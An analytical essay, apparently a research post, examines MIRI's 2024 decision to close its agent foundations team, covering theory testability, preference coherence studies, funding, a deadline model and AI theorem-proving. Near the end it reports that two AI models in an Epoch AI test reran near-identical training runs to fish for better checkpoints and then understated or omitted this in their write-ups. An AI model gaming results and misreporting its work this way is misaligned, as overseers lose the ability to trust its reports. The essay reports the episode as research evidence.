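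Another participant compared the field to string theory, drawing on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticism of it. The participant argued that string theorists study energies no experiment can reach, that agent foundations researchers study idealized superintelligent systems that don't exist, and that both use observations mainly as targets for their theories to fit. Altair called this a misconception, because he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The participant asked to see such a prediction.

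One researcher gave the example of his own prediction that language models, without special training, would be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs when short programs are the most likely to be chosen. He reported that they apparently are, but described the link to theory as very loose. The prediction is based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is decades older than MIRI's research, so the result is little evidence of what that research added.

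The comparison with string theory fairly describes the record up to 2025, but a theory of agency should become easier to test. AI companies build more capable agents every year, whereas physicists can't easily build an accelerator powerful enough to settle their question. If a theory of agency still makes no predictions, its supporters will have less excuse.

### Two answers about feedback

Wentworth gets his feedback from systems that already exist. On AXRP he compared biologists' models of *E. coli* to the inside of a neural network. Both are huge systems that seem to be pursuing something, and nobody has a good way to work out what that is from the low-level equations. When his theory advanced faster than he had expected and its applications more slowly, he wrote that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, though he wasn't yet very worried. About two years later he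 reported that his image editor had failed, which Altair's critic took as confirmation.

Kosoy relies more on mathematics. In a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Modeling versus Implementation*, a writer who appears to be Kosoy explained that confidence in a safety claim depends on three things: how closely the mathematical model matches the AI's actual code, how strong the evidence for the mathematical claim is, and how well the model's assumptions fit established science. The comment describes four levels of closeness:

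1. Developers prove theorems about the exact program they run.
2. They prove theorems about an impractical algorithm that is conceptually very close to their program.
3. The algorithm only inspired the program, which depends heavily on rules of thumb.
4. The model is something like AIXI, and developers have some reason to hope that real systems share its properties.

Under this scheme, if a program includes a component that nobody can analyze, developers can state the properties the component needs and test for them experimentally. They might also design the rest of the system so that, whatever the component outputs, the result is never worse than doing nothing. Another participant thought it unrealistic to expect anything better than the two loosest levels.

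Theorists have used proof to find their own mistakes, contrary to the claim that theory has no way to find its errors. Soares and colleagues proved that their own shutdown formula fails, and Matolcsi found the hot-stove gap in infra-Bayesian regret bounds without an experiment. But proof can't show that a definition picks out the right thing in the world. Wentworth learned that his definition of an agent was incomplete when he applied it to a bacterium. To answer the objection fully, researchers would need to derive a concept from theory and then use it to correctly predict something surprising about a real agent. The loose result about language models is the closest anyone came to this in the discussion.

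### The objection from deep learning

Critics who think deep learning removed the object of study attribute three assumptions to the older research:

- An advanced AI's decision process is separate from its model of the world, so someone could take it out and connect it to a different model.
- The decision process is much shorter than the world-model, and people can understand it.
- As AI systems become more powerful, their decisions approach an ideal theory that people can also state and understand.

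Large language models appear to violate all three. One network contains both the knowledge and the decision-making, and nobody can separate the two. The network learns concepts such as "hypothesis" and "cause" during training and stores them in the same tangled way as everything else. The training procedure is short and easy to read, but nobody can learn what the network has learned by reading it. Soares largely agrees, and has written that the first minds people make will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

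Wyeth also wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had intended to use Bayesian decision theory to build "glass-box" agents, whose reasoning people could inspect. Manheim, who had helped Rice sort the arguments for the research, replied that this was wrong, and that building a reliable agent was an eventual goal, as building rockets might be for someone taking high-school physics. Only two of the four arguments Rice and Manheim described involve building agents. Manheim also wrote that MIRI's researchers hadn't assumed Bayesian decision theory would work, and that they stopped largely because deconfusion was slow and everyone was badly wrong about the basics.

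Much of the published work supports Manheim. Demski and Garrabrant presented *Embedded Agency* as an informal survey of obstacles to good reasoning. A network that mixes everything together is still an embedded agent. Wyeth himself uses AIXI as a model of very intelligent agents, mainly to predict why alignment plans will fail, which doesn't require anyone to build it.

The reply works better for some results than for others. The shutdown formula assumes that programmers can write down an agent's goal and replace it with an adjusted one, which they can't do directly in a trained network. The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that act on proofs. Researchers who say they are modeling any possible agent also need a theory that is true of neural networks. Theorems that hold for capable agents however developers built them would support their position, as would signs that real models become more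 like ideal agents as they improve.

### What a capable agent has to know

Several researchers have recently proved theorems of the first kind. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They also showed how to extract the model just by watching which goals the agent chooses.

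Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. For each value of *k*, someone offers the agent a choice between two goals: making the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or making it open more than *k* times. A competent agent picks "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" at around 30. The switching point reveals the probability even if nobody can read the agent's code.

If P is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal and *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate, the extracted estimate is wrong by at most

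√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

An agent's choices can be used to estimate the probability of an event. If the true probability is one half and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.10 of the truth. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, it is within 0.01. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

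Richens and colleagues tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate. The average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem gives.

The original proof covered only agents that never act randomly and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions and showed that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original proof required. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced the worst-case requirement with one about average performance. It followed a line of argument that Wentworth set out in 2021 about which internal structures an agent must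 have to perform well.

Nayebi's proof treats prediction as a series of bets. If one bet wins 80% of the time and the opposite bet wins 20%, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability *w* loses 0.75*w* of the best possible success rate. An agent that loses at most 3% can therefore pick the worse bet at most 4% of the time. To do this well on many bets, it has to keep track of whatever distinguishes one situation from another, including things it saw earlier and can no longer see. If its tasks come in separate blocks, its internal information has to be modular in the same way. But no theorem of this type can show that an agent must keep distinctions that its tasks never test.

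These results count against the claim that deep learning left theorists with nothing to describe, because they apply to a neural network as much as to any other agent that performs well enough. But they don't support the assumption that decision-making is separable. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that an agent's behavior encodes a world-model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The knowledge could be spread throughout the network. None of these papers extracts a world-model from a large language model, and the environment tested had only 20 states.

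### Do models become more like ideal agents?

The assumption that capable systems come close to behaving as an ideal theory describes is easier to test on language models. An ideal agent has coherent preferences, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Altair's critic had asked how closely the systems that people want to align match this behavior.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options to reduce its influence on the answers. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. The rate fell sharply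 as models grew, to below 1% in the largest.

Later studies found the same pattern, but also some limits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven newer models in four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and never less than 88.9%. But the paper's main finding is that these preferences failed to work as incentives for what the models did. This matters more for alignment than the cycles do, since an agent in MIRI's sense acts on what it prefers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports highly transitive choices, but warns that transitivity is not enough for a stable preference, because the choices must also be unaffected by details with no economic importance.

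The absence of cycles is only weak evidence that a model has a single ranking. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of random noise affects every option, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared the number of such violations with the number that noise could produce. It found significant violations in every model and dataset, and in nearly all cases it could reject the explanation that the model had a single ranking plus noise.

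The later result doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose statistical model allows the value of some outcomes to vary more than that of others. If A's value varies a lot, A may beat B and C only slightly more than half the time, even though B almost always beats C. This breaks the 80% rule even though the three outcomes have a single ranking. But the later result does show that models are further from the simplest picture of an ideal agent than the count of cycles suggests.

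In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". It would be low in a system that competently pursued the wrong goal and high in a confused one.

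Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that was scattered rather than consistent. This held even for repeated attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the scattered share stayed the same or grew, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their scattered error (variance), so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

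Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the coherent agents in MIRI's theory are a poor guide to the most likely failures. But their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it can rise while the model improves. If a model's error falls from 8 units of bias and 2 of variance to 1 unit of each, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though its variance has halved. Wrong answers to science questions also reveal little about a model's goals, just as a student's wrong guesses in a physics exam reveal little about what the student wants. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets, and that consistent errors could dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly chosen goal. The commercial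 models they used are also well behind those of late 2026.

The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Larger models do rank outcomes more consistently, as one would expect from a theory of ideal agents, but the rankings are imperfect and don't reliably govern behavior. None of these experiments tested a theorem from MIRI's program. A direct test of tiling, for example, would let an AI modify itself or train a successor and then check whether the properties predicted to survive did. Demski's agents are still too different from language models for the theory to predict what those properties would be.

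## Whether enough time and effort had been spent to judge

Someone who thinks the theory could apply to real AI systems might still accept MIRI's decision if the research had a fair trial and progressed too slowly. People who reject the decision often argue that the trial was too small or that MIRI held the research to the wrong deadline.

### How much work MIRI paid for

The program was very small even when it was MIRI's main work. According to MIRI's *2016 in Review* (2017), the research team at the start of 2015 was Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Four people joined that year and Soares stopped doing research full time, which left six. MIRI (2016) said in a public question session that half the team had started on a separate machine learning agenda by the fall of 2016. If three people worked on agent foundations in each of 2013 and 2014, about four in 2015, and four or five in 2016,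 the program had used roughly 15 researcher-years by the time MIRI changed direction in 2017.

The size of the later team can only be estimated. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) names Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen as the researchers behind several of that year's main public results, with further work by interns and outside associates. Four full-time researchers from 2017 to June 2024 would add 30 researcher-years, bringing the total to about 45, or one year's work for a university department of 45 researchers.

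MIRI spent about $50 million from 2013 to 2024, according to its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. It spent only about a tenth of this in the years when agent foundations was its main work.

| Years | Total spending | MIRI's main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | $5.1 million | Agent foundations |
| 2017–2020 | $19.5 million | The 2017 program |
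| 2021–2023 | $19.0 million | Searching for a new plan, then policy and communications |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | Policy and communications |

MIRI's large budgets in later years are a poor measure of how much effort went into agent foundations. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, but its largest research effort that year was the program it began in 2017, not agent foundations. It also attributed much of a budget overrun to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. MIRI (2019) expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020, but MIRI (2018) had told donors that it was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" than for engineering.

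Garrabrant's total compensation in 2023 was about $207,000. Four researchers at that rate would have cost about $830,000, or 12% of what MIRI spent that year. On these assumptions, the whole program cost about $11 million from 2013 to mid-2024, excluding overheads after 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI nearly three times as much in a single grant in 2017.

Garrabrant's case suggests that a few more people could have made a big difference. He joined MIRI in December 2015 and the next year developed logical induction, which MIRI called its largest progress to date by a significant margin.

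The record after 2016 is less encouraging. Garrabrant forecast how much public progress MIRI would make in 2018, using its five-point scale, and later scored the results. Decision theory scored 2 against a forecast of 3, models of the world scored 1 against a forecast of 3, and robust delegation scored 1 against a forecast of 2. Subsystem alignment and a category for everything else both scored 2, as he had forecast. But more of the research stayed private that year than he had expected, and MIRI warned that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress.

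Soares wrote in 2019 that in research of this kind, years can pass between sizable results. He was defending the 2017 program, which he gave up on a year later, so the remark may have been too hopeful. If it is true, though, a few years without a sizable result from about four people are weak evidence that a subject is exhausted.

In the comments on MIRI's January 2024 update, one reader argued in more detail for a larger trial. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken belief in absolute rest. Even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, did not take the last step. The reader thought that alignment researchers might be similarly stuck, and that people with different starting points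 could solve the problem, or at least become much less confused, within ten years.

This is a good reason not to treat the failure of a few like-minded people as proof that a problem is too hard, but it gives little reason to expect success in ten years. For each breakthrough like Einstein's, there may be many problems on which no such breakthrough came.

### Whether more money in 2016 would have helped

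In 2016, Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant that would have nearly doubled MIRI's team. Money was a constraint that year. MIRI was $160,000 short after its fall fundraiser and wrote that it could expand only if it felt confident about funding for the next few years (MIRI 2016).

In 2026 a former DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations argued that Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more money, because MIRI had recognized the dangers of advanced AI years before more prestigious institutions did, which was evidence that it understood the subject. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million to MIRI, compared with almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. The researcher thought these choices had made MIRI a small, niche part of the field it founded.

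Wei Dai objected that a bigger grant in 2016 would have paid for MIRI's plan to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. When asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, he pointed to its stated plan from around 2013 and said that, as far as he remembered, MIRI did not clearly retract it until much later. He added that a former MIRI employee had told him, some time after 2016, that the institute was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. The former DeepMind researcher replied that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve agent foundations, so a team that got stuck would not have built anything dangerous, while success would have made the team much less confused about what to do next.

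Another participant doubted Dai's account for a different reason. Yudkowsky has said he did his crying in 2015, and the participant took this to mean that he already thought superintelligence would arrive before a solution to alignment. If so, it would be odd for him to be planning a triumphant launch a year later.

They were mostly arguing about whether MIRI was safe to fund. MIRI's later choices are the best evidence on the separate question of whether the money would have produced more theory. Its income rose from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million in 2017, and large gifts brought it to $25.6 million in 2021. MIRI used the first increase mainly to recruit for the 2017 program, which it thought would benefit more from a larger team than agent foundations would. Even after the second increase, it did not try to expand the agent foundations team.

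A larger grant in 2016 would probably have paid for a few more theorists for a year or two, but it is much less likely that MIRI would have kept a team of ten on agent foundations until 2024. The trial stayed small largely because MIRI's leaders preferred other work, so the complaint that it was too small applies to them at least as much as to Open Philanthropy.

### The deadline as a calculation

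MIRI's official reason for closing the team was that significant results were unlikely to come in time. A simple model helps to separate the judgments behind that reason. Let *q* be the chance that the approach can work at all, *r* the chance in any one year that researchers complete a useful theory if it can, and *T* the number of years until powerful AI. The chance that the theory is ready first is

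*q* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*).

MIRI published a figure only for *T*, the median of nine years until AGI in its fall 2023 poll. The values of *q* and *r* below, the long timeline of 30 years, and the 20-year halt in AI development are invented for illustration.

| Assumptions | AI in 9 years | 9 years plus halt | AI in 30 years | 30 years plus halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *q* = 50%, *r* = 3% | 12% | 29% | 30% | 39% |
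| B: as A, but *r* = 6% | 21% | 42% | 42% | 48% |
| C: as A, but *q* = 5% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| D: as A, but *r* = 0.3% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Under assumptions A, time matters a lot. A halt more than doubles the chance of success on the short timeline, and using the poll's mean of 14.6 years instead of its median raises the chance from 12% to 18%. But if there is only a 10% chance of a halt, the overall chance of success on the short timeline rises from 12% to only about 14%.

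A 12% chance of solving one of the most important problems would still be a bargain at $830,000 a year. Dewey thought in 2017 that a 10% chance was worth funding. A nine-year deadline therefore does not by itself justify closing the team. MIRI's leaders must also have thought that the approach was unlikely to work, that progress was extremely slow, or that they had a better use for the money.

The main disagreement is therefore about *q* and *r*. Two people can both expect AGI in nine years and still disagree about the team, if one holds A and the other holds D. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people should become more intelligent before they attempt alignment, which is close to D because it implies a very low *r* for anyone alive today. The reader who hoped for a solution within ten years was closer to B, or even more optimistic. Those who call the closure overdue mostly hold something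 like C, in which the chance of success cannot exceed 5% however long the researchers have.

Under Assumptions B, doubling the number of researchers would raise the chance on the short timeline from 12% to 21%, if it also doubled the speed of progress. Soares would doubt that progress would speed up that much, because he thinks that alignment researchers don't "stack".

The model leaves out partial results, which could be useful even without a finished theory. It also keeps *r* constant, although AI systems that help with the research could raise it.

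### Seeking a halt without theorists

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it hoped for an international halt "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". Somebody has to look for that path, so it seems inconsistent for MIRI to campaign for a halt while parting with people who would know how to use the time.

The reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter who raised this objection also considered a possible answer, that MIRI's leaders expect genetically enhanced people to solve alignment during the halt. In that case, the reader argued, MIRI should want to give those people as much earlier work as possible.

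Another commenter wrote that the goal should be to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. The model gives nearly the same rule when the chance of success is small, because the formula is then close to *q* × *r* × *T*. Doubling the rate of progress does as much good as doubling the time, and a halt during which nobody does research achieves nothing. The commenter thought it made sense to work only on a halt, and not on faster research, if the halt would be almost complete and last indefinitely.

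The MIRI staff member who answered the first reader did not dispute that alignment research would be useful during a halt, but MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. The staff member sorted possible projects by whether they were alignment work and whether they would be valuable with or without a halt. MIRI was open to promising projects of all four kinds. Somebody then asked for a rough idea of which alignment work might qualify, but nobody in the discussion gave one.

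This reply removes the contradiction, because an organization can want more time for research and still think that one line of research would waste it, as someone who holds C or D would. But the reply also makes the official reason less important. If a halt lasted for decades, the "relevant timeframes" would be decades too, and a shortage of time would no longer be a reason to avoid slow research. MIRI could consistently give that reason only because it thought a halt was unlikely and the team would probably have to finish without one.

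A few theorists might still be worth keeping as insurance, because a halt could begin suddenly, for example after an accident, and MIRI had found that recruiting agent foundations researchers was slow. One reader of the January update suggested training people for several years, as universities do, before concluding that nobody could solve the problem.

MIRI could have afforded to keep funding agent foundations research as insurance, but not as easily as its 2021 income suggests. In 2024 it took in $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million. Its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024, enough to cover a little over two years of spending at the 2024 rate. The researchers also continued their work elsewhere, so MIRI's decision did not end it.

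### Whether the judgment covers newer research

Some people accept MIRI's verdict on its own work but deny that it applies to the rest of the field. In one online discussion, a participant argued that MIRI's loss of hope should count against neglected approaches to AI safety in general, because MIRI was the first to fund such research and its leaders had a good track record. Another participant agreed that MIRI's own lines of work probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but was optimistic about others. These included natural abstractions, singular learning theory, computational mechanics (which studies what an ideal predictor must remember about a process), and work on agents with incomplete preferences (those that do not rank every pair of options). As far as this participant knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had been following only the work on natural abstractions.

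MIRI's leaders had a chance to take the two best-developed alternatives, Wentworth's and Kosoy's agendas, into account. Soares reviewed Wentworth's work at length in 2023. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate, and in 2019 MIRI reported that Demski had moved away from treating learning and decision-making as separate problems, towards an approach like hers.

But MIRI could not have considered later results. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translating concepts and Appel and Kosoy's general regret bounds both date from 2025. They are better than what either agenda had when MIRI decided, so they should change judgments about how quickly theorists produce results. In the model, they are a reason to use a higher *r* for the newer research, and perhaps a higher *q*. They don't change *T*, so someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can admire both results and still think they came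 too late.

### Manheim's defense of mathematical research

Before MIRI closed the team, Yudkowsky had already said that timelines were too short for agent foundations research to have much effect, and David Manheim had responded. Manheim admitted that the research was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, and thought it would be foolish to neglect more urgent work for it. He still considered Yudkowsky's conclusion premature, partly because short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed, not just the mathematical ones.

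He also thought people were using the wrong deadline. Regulation, limited deployment and human supervision might keep roughly human-level AI under control for a decade or even two, but he did not expect them to work on systems far more intelligent than people. The deadline for the theory would then be the arrival of superintelligence, which could come well after the AGI in MIRI's poll. Ten extra years would raise the chance on the short timeline from 12% to 22% under assumptions A. The argument fails if human-level systems lead to much more capable ones within months.

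Manheim added that theory helps other safety researchers in the meantime, since many of them study problems that theorists identified years earlier. For example, MIRI's work on subsystem alignment led to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Garrabrant, Evan Hubinger and three others about trained systems that pursue goals of their own. MIRI was very happy with the research that others did in response. So even an unfinished theory can be useful, which the model doesn't account for.

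He also argued that mathematical research is unlikely to make AI more capable. One commenter was less sure, and had avoided publishing several ideas for more than a year because they seemed useful for building stronger systems.

On priorities, Manheim argued that mathematical research takes little away from other safety work. He did not think research on language model safety was badly short of money, and he thought many people who could contribute to the mathematics would be less suited to experiments on neural networks. A commenter added that mathematicians are cheap to fund because they don't need teams of programmers or large amounts of computing power.

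MIRI's experience supports Manheim's point about people, since MIRI recruited engineers and agent foundations researchers in different ways and had much more trouble finding the researchers. His point about money is harder to apply to MIRI, which paid its theorists, policy staff and communications staff from the same shrinking reserves. That point is a better argument for other donors to support the theorists than for MIRI to keep them.

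## Whether AI that proves theorems reopens the question

MIRI's leaders closed the agent foundations team in 2024 based on their estimate of how fast people could do theory. By the end of 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics. If they can also solve problems in the theory of agents, the 2024 estimate is out of date. But the same progress is also a sign that powerful AI is closer. In the deadline calculation, tripling the speed of research while cutting the available time to a third leaves the chance of success about the same.

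### How cheap proofs have become

djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the prime numbers fall.

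In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total would come to only about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, a small fraction of what MIRI paid a researcher for a year.

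Some of the work in agent foundations is proving theorems. About 18 months passed before anyone wrote out full proofs of Wentworth's two main theorems. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower regret bounds still don't meet, and closing that gap is a precise mathematical problem. Kosoy's agenda probably has the most to gain from AI that proves theorems, because she built it around well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once.

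### Proving a statement and finding one

All of these tasks start from an exact statement. In agent foundations, researchers have often found it harder to work out what the statement should be.

Before 2016, for example, researchers knew many of the properties they wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics, but they lacked the logical induction criterion, from which those properties follow. A late-2026 model given that criterion might well find an algorithm that satisfies it and derive the properties. Coming up with the criterion was a different kind of task, because nobody could look up whether it was right.

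The five-and-ten problem is still at the earlier stage. MIRI's researchers proved that their agent takes the $5, but they have no definition of what would have happened if it had taken the $10. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, explained that such definitions are hard to find because a world in which a false mathematical statement is true does not exist, so nobody can examine one. Researchers need philosophical progress just to list the properties a good definition should have.

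The same participant thought that many of the field's problems were either ill-defined or too hard. Tiling research, for instance, relies on proofs about programs, and programs are so complicated and varied that it is hard to prove much about them in general. A working mathematician agreed. So a better prover may still fail to solve some of the problems that researchers have stated exactly.

Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. They can compare a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis with the conjecture mathematicians have been discussing since 1859, but there is no agreed definition of "corrigible" or "agent" to compare a formal version with.

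Mathematicians now make a similar distinction in their own subject. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, call the new situation "proof abundance", a phrase they take from Terence Tao. When proofs were scarce, mathematicians built careers and prizes around them, although solving problems was always a proxy for insight and new concepts. Brune and van Erven think imagination is now the main bottleneck. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also expect judgment and vision to matter more in a mathematician's work, now that a language model can produce a decent result within an hour.

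But the two tasks overlap, and AI could help with definitions in at least two ways. One is to apply a known idea in a new field. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), says his favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from ergodic theory where nobody expects it. OpenAI's model used this trick in two of its solutions, on problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Progress in agent foundations has often come from similar borrowing, as when Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism on imprecise probability.

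AI could also find the faults in a definition sooner. Matolcsi published the hot-stove objection more than two years after infra-Bayesianism appeared. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 were counterexamples, so a model asked to attack a new definition might find such a flaw in hours. Theorists could then discard bad ideas much faster, although they would still have to think of better ones.

The total gain depends on how theorists spend their time. If they spend half of it on proofs and counterexamples, and AI reduces that half to nothing, they will work twice as fast. If they spend a tenth of it that way, the same AI will make them only 11% faster.

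### What theorists have found when they try it

In March 2026, a LessWrong user asked in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* whether anyone was using AI for agent foundations research. The user hoped models could search for insights and explain them to skilled people, as well as prove theorems.

Wentworth and Lorell's side gave a discouraging reply. Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together.

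Coding was going much better. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had sped up their work dramatically and could quickly run simple experiments, though it had "mediocre taste". Someone later asked whether Fable and Sol, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, were better at novel theory. One participant had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. Another was still testing both and had so far found them better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

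This is weak evidence about the best models of December 2026, because it is the experience of a few people and the original reply came months before the autumn's mathematical results. It does match the distinction between the two tasks, since the models were useful for known facts, routine proofs and code, but poor at new concepts.

AI has also begun to help state problems. While a mathematician was writing *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to draw colleagues into the field, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. The mathematician released them as a public collection that others could correct and add to. Models can write down many problems, but someone who understands the subject still has to decide which are worth solving.

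### Who would direct the research

The hopeful case for agent foundations is that if AI can do much of the labor, a few people who know which questions matter could achieve far more than they could in 2024. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* observed that the big breakthroughs so far have come from strong professionals who asked models to prove important results. The commenter who drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision had made a similar argument in 2024.

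On this view, the closure was a mistake to the extent that it left fewer experts ready in 2026. The damage was limited because Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant kept working on theory. But MIRI had always found such researchers hard to recruit, so the field can't quickly make up for any who leave or never joined.

Experts may matter less where success is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set up AI agents that read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small scale. Each agent tried to reduce one of ten known failures, such as deception or sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents human ideas to start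 from didn't help.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could measure the results with benchmarks. They cite an argument that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment may let errors through. Finding the right definition of an agent is one of those tasks.

Wentworth and Lorell have the same worry. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, they accept that they would have to hand some work to AI if time were short. But they expect human understanding to be the main bottleneck even then, because someone must be able to "distinguish slop from actual progress". They therefore intend to keep working on the foundations themselves until very late.

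Experts already find it hard to agree about theories that people wrote. One commenter on the same update accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon had found in Aristotle's followers. The commenter, who had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, thought natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular object and a category like "tree", and didn't consider them much progress. This disagreement isn't about whether the theorems are correct, so no proof can settle it. An AI that produced many more such theories would leave people with more disagreements of this kind.

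Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, was even more pessimistic. In the discussion about mathematicians, he wrote that it isn't feasible to point people at the parts of the problem that matter. Few people seem inclined to keep a large, unresolved question in mind for years. He guessed that tripling the past two decades of alignment research would not come close to solving alignment. If he is right, experts would probably also struggle to explain to an AI what they want from it.

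People could avoid this bottleneck by letting AI do the understanding too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentions this option for mathematics, though he would prefer to keep human understanding at the center. The option is much worse for agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems because they thought people could not safely delegate them. If only an untrusted AI understood a correct theory of trust, the AI's developers could not use the theory to decide whether to trust it.

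The sceptical case is therefore a better argument against relying on AI than against funding theorists, because if the field is short of people who can recognize a good definition, it needs more of them.

### A test of invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI models could come up with a new idea in machine learning. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, cut off their internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently done this with a method in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes, but neither model had seen the paper describing it.

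On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains that didn't come from the method. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye had to go through the work to find this out, even though the task had a numerical score, which somebody checking a new definition of agency would not have.

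Newer models that had probably memorized the human paper did not fully solve the task either, so part of the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea, which makes the test less clear as evidence about invention. The test also compared the models with one method that was already known to work, and most human researchers with the same budget might have failed to match it. Still, the models reused what they knew and presented it as more than it was, which fits what Wentworth and Lorell's side had reported about novel theory.

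Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Someone deciding whether to train theorists has to consider how long the weakness will last.

### Less time to use the help

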